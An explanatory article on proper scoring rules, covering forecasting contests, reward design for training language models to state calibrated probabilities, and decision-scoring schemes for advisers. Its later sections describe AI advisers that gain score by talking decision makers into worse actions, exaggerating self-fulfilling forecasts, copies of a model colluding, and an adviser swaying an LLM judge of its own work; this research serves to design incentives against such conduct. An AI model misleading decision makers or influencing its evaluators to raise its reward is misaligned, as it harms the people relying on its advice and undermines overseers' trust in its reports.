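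The gain from such hedging can be tiny, since with 32 events the honest expert would already win more than 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately honest if they are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and neither expects to be far ahead. Exaggeration is therefore most worrying in short contests and among entrants who are well behind.

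An organiser who can pay everyone can avoid the problem by using Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme, in which each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. That average is again a baseline, and forecasters keep their incentive to report honestly because nobody's payment depends on who finishes first.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues prove that when there is a single prize, no deterministic rule can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning. With two forecasters, the first one's chance could be (1 + the rival's Brier score − her own) / 2. In the example, her expected chance is 0.505 if she is honest and 0.494 if she says 0.95, so exaggerating no longer helps her.

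A single lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it is barely better than chance at identifying the better forecaster. If the events are independent, the organiser can run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows.

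## Training models on scored probabilities

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities by using a proper scoring rule as the reward. Group baselines suit this task well because the model can forecast the same shop's quarter many times, and developers can score every forecast against a single result.

### From a dated question to an update

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes a question, such as whether a shop will meet its sales target by 31 March, and chooses an information cutoff, such as 10 January.
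2. The model reads only material from before the cutoff and produces several forecasts, each after its own chain of reasoning.
3. Once the result is in, the scoring rule turns each forecast into a reward. Training maximises rewards, so with the Brier score the reward is −(forecast − outcome)².
4. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
5. The update makes forecasts that beat the average, and the reasoning behind them, more likely.

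Developers rarely wait for the events. Most train on questions that have already resolved and hide everything published after the cutoff.

The table shows four forecasts for a shop whose true chance is 0.7. The last column matters later.

| Forecast | Reward minus group average if the shop meets its target | The same if it misses | Average of the two cases | Average after dividing by the group's standard deviation |
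|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | 0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | −0.055 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.095 | −0.205 | 0.005 | 0.42 |

An update based on any single result favours the wrong probability. It favours 0.8 if the shop meets its target and 0.5 if it misses. Only the average over many such shops favours 0.7.

The group's average reward depends on the outcome, so it is a hindsight baseline. Subtracting it adds no bias as long as the forecast can't affect the event. It removes luck that the four forecasts share, just as scoring two forecasters on the same questions does. In this example, subtracting the group average reduces the variance of the rewards from 0.030 to 0.011.

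### What the training achieves

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A larger run added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. For each market question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error here means the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

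| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Part of the lead over o1 probably comes from combining seven forecasts, which reduces noise even without training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues improved an untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 by taking the median of five forecasts. The market did much better than every model in the table.

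Other projects report similar gains. *Future-as-Label* lowered the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence. Training improved its calibration by 30–40% and cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. Its Brier score on 265 questions was 0.254, against 0.256 for the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too small to rank the two models, and answering 0.5 to every yes/no question would have scored 0.25.

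In the Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because a second pass let it memorise the outcomes. This risk depends on the data. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model on the results of gene experiments, and it was still well calibrated on unseen genes after 15 passes.

### Five proper rules compared

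In theory, a developer could train on any proper scoring rule. To test whether the choice matters in practice, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. They changed only the reward between runs, keeping the data, the number of updates and the eight forecasts per question the same.

Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two beta scores. The spherical score divides p, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Beta scores let the developer choose which range of probabilities counts most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5. The table gives results on 965 held-out questions.

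| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because its formula penalizes misstating a chance of 0.1 less than a thousandth as much as misstating a chance of 0.5 by the same amount. The model therefore gets almost no signal about unlikely events, and only 28.5% of the test events happened.

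The differences among the other four rules are mostly noise from training. When Turtel and colleagues ran the Brier and log versions with three random seeds each, the log version had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. But single Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the differences among the four rules. The log version was still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one of its three runs was no better than the Brier runs. In a statistical model of the errors, the log-trained forecasts had less random scatter, while the Brier-trained ones contained more information about the outcomes. Log training may therefore suit an adviser whose single forecast someone acts on directly.

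### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model can also forecast whether its own answer is right. Ordinary training on questions with known answers pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q as well, and added a Brier term. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

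reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability as its confidence.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the log score brings this problem back. The expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer gets 0. A heavier weight on correctness narrows that range but can't eliminate it, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

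Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They also trained the model separately on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary training | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
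| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without such an analysis. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right reached 0.07 on HotpotQA, nearly as good as the RLCR model with the analysis, but this approach requires running a second large model. On unfamiliar subjects, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so users can't take it at face value.

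### Overconfidence from group standardisation

When GRPO is used to train models to forecast uncertain events, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes them poorly calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec first showed this in an artificial setting with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. Instead of a language model, they used a table to choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category, and the reward was the log score. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell.

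| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without standardisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the artificial setting, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5. The true rates were spread evenly, so those above 0.5 averaged 0.75, and the 0.99 forecasts were too high by an average of 0.24. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. On the gene data, GRPO's score on validation questions began to fall early in training, so stopping sooner would have limited the damage.

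The four forecasts in the first table show how this happens. Their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.079 if the shop meets its target and 0.146 if it misses, because a miss puts the rewards for cautious and bold forecasts further apart. Dividing by these standard deviations gives a miss about half the weight of a success. The best forecast is then 0.8 instead of 0.7, as the last column of the table shows.

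Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive a general formula. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if k happens. In large groups, standardised training pushes the model towards the probabilities that a proper score would favour if each outcome's chance were proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

The formula omits a small constant that developers add to σ(k) to avoid dividing by zero. The target is correct only if every outcome has the same σ(k). Subtracting the group mean without dividing by σ(k) leaves the target unchanged.

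A worked consequence for yes/no questions shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the true chance is q and the forecasts cluster near p with a small spread s. If the event happens, the Brier reward is −(1 − forecast)², which changes at a rate of 2(1 − p) near p, so the standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − p)s. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −forecast² and the standard deviation is about 2ps. Dividing q by the first and 1 − q by the second, then rescaling so that the two add up to 1, gives

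effective target = qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

If q is 0.7 and the forecasts are correct, the target is 0.845. Once the forecasts reach 0.845, the target becomes 0.93, and once they reach 0.93, it becomes 0.97. The target's odds equal the true odds multiplied by the forecast's odds. The target is therefore above the current forecasts whenever the true chance exceeds 0.5 and below them whenever it is less than 0.5, so the forecasts keep moving until they reach an extreme. Bereket and Leskovec observed this pattern.

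Using another smooth proper rule doesn't help. Damani and colleagues give a general expression for how such rules change with the forecast, and it implies the same ratio between the two standard deviations. When forecasts are tightly clustered, standardisation in effect replaces the proper score with the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts.

The same drift appears in training on real events. In the Polymarket experiments, Turtel and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the division and kept everything else the same. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. The version without the division sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they penalised such text in the larger run.

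Ye and colleagues tested standardisation on a model that searches for news before forecasting questions, which often have more than two possible outcomes. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it can reach 2. The untrained model scored 0.731, compared with 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability.

| Reward in training | Brier score with standardisation | Brier score without |
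|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

With the log reward, standardised training left the model worse than a uniform guess. With the Brier reward, about half the gap came from 121 unusable outputs out of 3,188, which received the worst possible score. The gap was still significant under both rewards among usable forecasts. How often the outcome the model rated most likely happened did not differ significantly, so standardised training mainly worsened the stated probabilities.

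### More than two outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, the same distortion can make a model underconfident. Suppose a shop's profit has a 0.4 chance of being on plan, 0.3 of being below it and 0.3 of being above it. The forecasts cluster around these correct values and differ only in how much probability they give to "on plan", with the rest split equally. The scores then vary 1.5 times as much if the profit is on plan as they do otherwise. Dividing each outcome's chance by the spread of its scores, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives a target of 0.31 for "on plan" and 0.35 for each of the others, so the most likely outcome gets the lowest target.

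Ye and colleagues prove that the distortion sharpens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, and warn that it can otherwise flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. In their runs, the distortion made the forecasts too sharp. Their formula assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but an agent that runs its own searches may read different articles each time.

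### Several forecasts of one outcome

A question that stays open for weeks can supply more than one training example. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each event on an average of about four dates, using only the news available by each date, and scored every forecast against the final outcome. Each group contained 16 forecasts from the same date, because later forecasts draw on better information and would look more skilful for that reason alone.

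Training on several dates per event instead of one lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was largest for early forecasts, falling from 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the event to 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same number of updates, so the single-date version repeated each example about four times as often, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

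Several other models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained model had collected than with articles the untrained model had collected. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, so it had improved more at turning evidence into probabilities than at finding evidence.

Reusing an outcome for forecasts at several dates doesn't bias the training, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when its parts depend on each other. But these forecasts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The 3,965 examples in this training set come from only 1,028 events, and an upset pushes the updates for all of an event's dates in the same direction. If the noise at four dates had a correlation of 0.8, the four forecasts would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

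Evaluators face the same problem. The test set had 797 event-date pairs from 230 events, and treating the pairs as independent could understate the standard error by a factor of up to 1.9. Ye and colleagues therefore resampled whole events to calculate confidence intervals. Someone training an adviser on shops that share regional demand would need to resample whole regions.

### Answers in the evidence

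Training on past events works only if the model has no way of knowing what happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where later information gets into the evidence, from parametric leakage, where the model saw the outcome in its pretraining text. With either kind, training rewards confident forecasts that the evidence available beforehand would not justify, so the model may learn to trust its evidence too much.

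To prevent parametric leakage, Ye and colleagues trained a model released in July 2025 only on events from August 2025 onwards. Feature leakage is harder to rule out because websites misdate articles and update old ones. Turtel and colleagues used another model to check the headlines for anything nobody could have known at the time, and dropped the affected questions from the test set.

Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. For example, a question about whether a shop will go out of business before 2030 can resolve by 2026 only if the shop has already done so. Every such question in a 2026 collection of resolved questions therefore has the answer "yes". To avoid this problem, the researchers limited the Polymarket test set to questions originally due to close before they assembled it.

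*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked answers by training on questions that have not yet resolved. It stores each forecast and adds the reward when the event resolves, so the model can't be updated until then.

### Penalties and floors that move the best forecast

Developers often add terms to the reward to keep training stable, and these can change which forecast gets the highest reward. One common addition is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(expected reward / penalty weight).

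Suppose the true chance is 0.7, and the original model outputs 0.6 nine times as often as 0.7. The expected Brier reward for 0.7 is only 0.01 higher than for 0.6. With a penalty weight of 0.005, the best policy still outputs 0.6 more often than not, but with a weight of 0.001 it almost always outputs 0.7. Because the penalty can keep forecasts away from the true chance, Turtel and colleagues left it out of the five-rule comparison. Bereket and Leskovec kept one with a weight of 0.001, and their unstandardised models were well calibrated, so a small penalty need not noticeably harm calibration.

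*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tries to stop an agent's stated confidence c from collapsing to 0 or 1 by adding a bonus of 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5. If the bonus is added to the Brier reward with weight w, the best report for a true chance p becomes (p + 2w) / (1 + 4w). With w = 0.1, an agent with a 0.9 chance of success does best by reporting 0.79. If group standardisation caused the collapse, removing it is a better fix because the honest report is then still optimal.

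Ye and colleagues point out that the log score stops being proper if the developer limits it by raising the actual outcome's probability to 0.001, whenever the forecast put it lower, before taking the logarithm. A forecast of 0 then gets no penalty when the event doesn't happen and a penalty of only 6.9 when it does. If the true chance is below about 0.0027, or one in 370, forecasting 0 has a better expected score than forecasting the true chance.

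The five-rule comparison avoids this by limiting the forecast itself, so that a stated 0 counts as 0.001 whatever the outcome. But all forecasts below 0.001 still score the same, so the model can't learn to tell a one-in-2,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

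## When accurate prediction and good advice conflict

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who can't influence the event maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But advisers usually can influence the event, because the decision maker acts on their forecasts. An adviser judged only on accuracy may score better by steering the decision maker towards a worse action if its result is easier to predict.

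### Talking down the better action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example. Action 1 has a 0.5 chance of success and action 2 has a 0.25 chance. An adviser who knows this forecasts each action's chance of success, and the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast. The adviser receives a log score only for that action's forecast, because nobody sees what the other action would have done.

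If the adviser is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the adviser's expected log score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the adviser says 0.2 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, and the expected score improves to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56. The false 0.2 doesn't lower the adviser's score, because action 1 isn't taken and the forecast is never tested, but it halves the decision maker's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25.

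Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the Brier score has the same flaw. Lying improves the adviser's expected score from 0.25 to 0.19. The score includes a luck term, p(1 − p) for an event with chance p. The adviser normally can't control this term, but here the adviser's forecasts determine which action's luck term enters the score.

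When there are two actions and a strictly proper scoring rule treats success and failure alike, an adviser can get a better expected score by steering the decision-maker to the worse action whenever the two actions' chances of success add up to less than 1. The worse action's chance is then further from 0.5, so its result is easier to predict. If a shop has a 0.55 chance of meeting its sales target under promotion A and 0.50 under B, the adviser has no reason to lie. If a harder target lowers those chances to 0.40 and 0.35, the adviser gets a better expected score by talking the owner into B.

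Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule resolves this conflict for a single adviser if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike, so it contains no information about which outcomes are desirable. The decision maker can avoid this limitation by choosing partly at random, paying more for better outcomes or consulting several advisers.

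Paying an expert only for improving on an earlier forecast can still reward misleading advice. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for B, while an expert believes 70% and 80%. An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert has not changed. If the expert instead raises A's forecast to 70% and lowers B's below that, the manager hires A, and the expert earns an expected 0.01 under the Brier score for correcting A's forecast.

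### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheme in which the decision maker gives every action some chance of selection and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. If the decision maker takes an action that had a 5% chance, the score for that forecast is multiplied by 20. Each action's forecast therefore has an average weight of 1, however rarely the action is taken.

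For the two actions in the example, an honest adviser's expected Brier score is now 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whatever the selection probabilities. Reporting 0.2 instead of 0.5 for action 1 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to that score, so the adviser no longer gains by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant picks a question at random and divides its mark by the chance of picking it, each student's expected total is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

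They also prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen. With a single adviser, exceptions exist but are rare. The decision maker therefore has to take the worse action sometimes, and the less often this happens, the noisier the adviser's score becomes.

| Chance of taking action 2 | Multiplier on its score | Overall chance of success | Variance of an honest adviser's score |
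|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.375 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.488 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.498 | 8.1 |

The most that the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 from each score before dividing lowers the variance in the 5% case from 1.5 to 1.0. This doesn't affect the adviser's incentives, because the subtracted amount averages 0.25 per action whatever the adviser reports.

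Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a really bad action if a random draw selects it, and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action. These objections don't apply to a head office that already assigns promotions by coin toss. In that case the forecasts don't influence the choice, so an ordinary proper score is enough.

The reweighted rules have worked in simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used strictly proper decision scoring rules to train agents that each held part of the relevant information. The agents learned to solve a problem in which the best action depends on the situation.

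### Paying for the result

A simpler solution is to give the adviser a share of the profit. The adviser then wants the decision maker to succeed, but has no particular reason to state an accurate forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that a decision maker can reward honest forecasts of only the recommended action's expected utility, meaning the average value of its results to the decision maker, without giving the adviser a reason to recommend a worse action.

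Suppose two actions have the same expected profit, but one has a certain result and the other a variable one. If the adviser's expected score were higher for the certain action, it would still be higher after a tiny improvement made the variable action the better choice, so the adviser would recommend the worse action. Actions with equal expected profit must therefore give the adviser equal expected scores, so the score cannot include a bonus for correctly forecasting the spread of profits or the chance of a large loss.

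If expected results are always positive, the simplest suitable rule is

score = m × y − m²/2

where m is the result the adviser predicts and y is the actual result. If the true mean is μ, the expected score is mμ − m²/2. This is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, recommending action 1 and predicting 0.5 earns 0.125 on average. Recommending action 2 earns at most 0.031, so the adviser prefers the better action and states its true chance.

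Stating m is like buying m shares in the result, at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily with each purchase. The total price is m²/2, and the adviser stops buying when the next share would cost more than it is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from a few edge cases, every proper rule amounts to selling or giving the adviser shares in this way. The adviser may not hold a negative number of shares, because they would then earn more when the result is worse.

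For yes/no results, doubling this score gives y − (m − y)², the reward Damani and colleagues used to train models to state their confidence. In their setup, the model's answer corresponds to the recommended action.

Rewarding the adviser for results brings back the outcome's noise. An honest forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the outcome is a success or a failure, but under the new rule the adviser scores 0.375 after a success and −0.125 after a failure. With shop profits, recommending A instead of B raises the expected score by (102² − 100²)/2 = 202, while the score's standard deviation is about 2,000. This ratio of about one to ten is the same as for the profits.

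The decision maker can still subtract terms that the adviser can't influence. Suppose each share pays the shop's profit, adjusted for last quarter's profit and regional demand. The adjustments don't depend on the recommendation, so promotion A keeps its advantage of 202, but the standard deviation falls to about 930. As with a hindsight baseline, adjusting for regional demand is safe only if the advice doesn't change it. Subtracting the expected profit of whichever promotion the adviser recommended would be a mistake, because the adviser would then earn the same on average from recommending A or B.

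Subtracting a constant from every payment is also safe. An adviser who always recommends B and predicts 100 earns 5,000 on average, compared with 5,202 for the best advice, so subtracting 5,000 from every payment stops the head office from paying for advice that adds nothing. The general payment formula in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) also includes a separate term that may depend on outside data and other advisers' reports, but not on the adviser's own report.

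The main drawback of shares is that the decision maker has to put a number on how good each result is, which is easy for profit but hard for health or a career. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it honestly.

A decision maker who knows that the actions differ by at least some minimum amount can also reward a full forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a proper score to the utility is safe if the added score can never outweigh the smallest difference in expected utility between two actions. Suppose the decision maker knows that the chances of success differ by more than 0.2, and pays y + 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). An honest adviser then earns 0.65 from action 1 and 0.41 from action 2. If the weight were 5, action 2 would earn 4.31 and action 1 would earn 4.25, so the adviser would again have a reason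 to steer the decision maker towards action 2. For yes/no results the simple share rule already reveals the whole forecast, so the extra term is useful mainly when there are more than two possible outcomes.

### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson keeps the ordinary accuracy score but uses two or more advisers. Each adviser forecasts the result of every action. After an action is taken, each receives their own score for that action's forecast minus the average score of the others. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best.

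Suppose two advisers both know that the true chances of success are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. If one of them reports only 0.2 for action 1, the decision maker still takes action 1 because the other adviser forecasts 0.5, and the dishonest adviser's expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than the rival's. If both report 0.2, the decision maker takes action 2 and their scores are equal, but either could gain an expected advantage of 0.09 by switching to the truth. An adviser who exaggerates action 2's chance gets it chosen, but then scores worse on its result than an honest rival.

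When each adviser is scored by subtracting the other's score from their own, steering the decision maker towards a predictable action doesn't help, because it improves both advisers' scores equally. As in any paired comparison of forecasters, the subtraction also cancels luck that they share. Hudson proves that whenever no adviser can gain by changing their own report, the decision maker takes the best action and the advisers are honest about it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones, where the advisers' scores always add up to a constant, can achieve this. The basic version gives advisers no strict incentive to be accurate about the other actions.

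The proof depends on all advisers having the same information. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.75 for action A and 0.80 for action B, but a rival believes they are 0.60 and 0.80 and reports this honestly. If a better-informed adviser is also honest, the decision maker takes B and both advisers score zero. If that adviser instead says 0.81 for A, the decision maker takes A. The adviser's error then adds about 0.004 (0.06²) to its expected Brier score, while the rival's adds about 0.023 (0.15²), so the adviser gains 0.019 by steering the decision maker towards the worse action. Two copies of one model come closer to having the same information than two human experts do.

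Copies of one model might also collude. Zero-sum scoring removes one motive, because the advisers' combined score stays the same whatever they agree to. But if both copies preferred action 2 for some other reason, they could both understate how well action 1 would turn out without lowering that score. Della Penna lists collusion as an unsolved problem.

Hudson's experiments were small and artificial. A model forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker was more likely to choose actions that looked better. The training procedure deliberately accounted for how each forecast changed the decision. With an ordinary accuracy objective, forecasts became very accurate for the chosen action, but accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all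 actions and utility both kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer decisions. Training it against a slightly different version of its own forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than training in which forecasts did not influence the decision. These results show that the mechanism can work when a model has learned to manipulate, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

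Even an accurate forecast can mislead if it leaves out a distinction that matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm that can keep its old software or install a new version.

| Outcome | Value to the firm | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
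| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old software is worth 7.60 on average and the new version 7.45. If the adviser reports only a total chance of failure and the firm assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the estimates become 7.10 and 7.83, and the firm wrongly chooses the new version.

Hudson and colleagues therefore have a second adviser look for a finer breakdown that would change the decision. If the second adviser finds one, the second gains and the first loses. Otherwise, the first adviser does best by keeping the list of outcomes short.

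One experiment used this reward to train eight open language models to choose software tests that would help a judge compare two programs. Six of the eight learned to propose fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one model. The test results involved almost no luck and the models made no forecasts of uncertain events, so the experiment is better evidence for rewarding relevant information than for honest forecasting.

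### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also influence the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them. In this example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be accurate. The paper calls such self-fulfilling forecasts fixed points.

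A proper score usually doesn't favour a fixed point, where the forecast equals the true chance that results from giving it. Suppose a shop owner orders more stock after hearing an encouraging forecast. If the adviser says 0.7, the chance of meeting the target is 0.7, and every 0.1 added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.025, so 0.7 is the only accurate forecast.

| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Squared error | Luck term | Expected Brier score |
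|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.210 |

The adviser scores best by forecasting 0.8, which overstates the chance by 0.075. A small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty because the error is squared, but it makes the event more predictable in direct proportion to the exaggeration.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probabilities for almost every smooth relationship between forecasts and events, unless that forecast is at the edge of the possible range. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the two (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10.

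If the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts influence a yes/no event, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. But the stakes then have to vary enormously between forecasts. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

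Training can avoid the problem by treating each recorded result as fixed when updating the model. If the adviser starts with a forecast of 0.8, the target is met 72.5% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.725. Further rounds give 0.706 and 0.702, approaching the accurate forecast of 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several training methods of this kind reach fixed points under suitable conditions, but the fixed point isn't guaranteed to be desirable. In the bank example, it could be a forecast that a run is 90% likely.

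Training on past events can't reward a model for influencing outcomes, because a forecast can't change what has already happened. The risk arises when owners read the forecasts and developers then reward the model for its score, since forecasts that made events more predictable score higher. Hudson lists other ways this could happen, such as a model searching for the best-scoring forecast or developers repeatedly keeping the models that score best. A model trained only on history might also behave differently once it can influence results. These are possible mechanisms, not observations of deployed systems.

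Sometimes no simple forecast can be accurate, because the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no action and many cases. Both forecasts are then wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast, such as "many cases without distancing, few with it", solves this. It can be correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision and no hidden cause affects both the decision and the number of cases.

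Conditional forecasts make accuracy possible, but proper scores still don't guarantee it, because the adviser can again steer towards the more predictable action. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules in this setting. They also suggest removing the luck term from the Brier score by estimating it from several outcomes:

penalty = (q − share of successes)² − share × (1 − share) / (n − 1)

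Here q is the forecast and n is the number of outcomes observed for the action, which must be at least two. Suppose the adviser predicts 0.25, and 6 of 20 shops meet their targets. The penalty is 0.05² − 0.21/19 = −0.009. It is negative here by chance, but on average it equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. An accurate adviser therefore expects a penalty of zero for either action and has no reason to steer the choice between them.

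The adviser has no reason to recommend the better action either, so the decision maker must rely on the adviser's honesty about actions that nobody tries. The estimate also requires independent outcomes. If the 20 shops depend on the same regional demand, the formula subtracts too little for luck, and the adviser again gains by favouring the more predictable action.

### Advisers who influence their own evaluation

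In the cases so far, the adviser could influence the decision or the event, but not the record of what happened. It might also influence the record if another language model reads its plan before judging whether the plan worked. A persuasive plan could make the same result look more like a success.

Della Penna proposes settlement factorization, which separates the decision from the evaluation that determines the adviser's payment. The adviser's report may influence the decision as much as the decision maker likes, but it must affect the evaluation only through that decision. For example, a shop adviser's payment could depend on audited profits rather than on a summary the adviser helped write.

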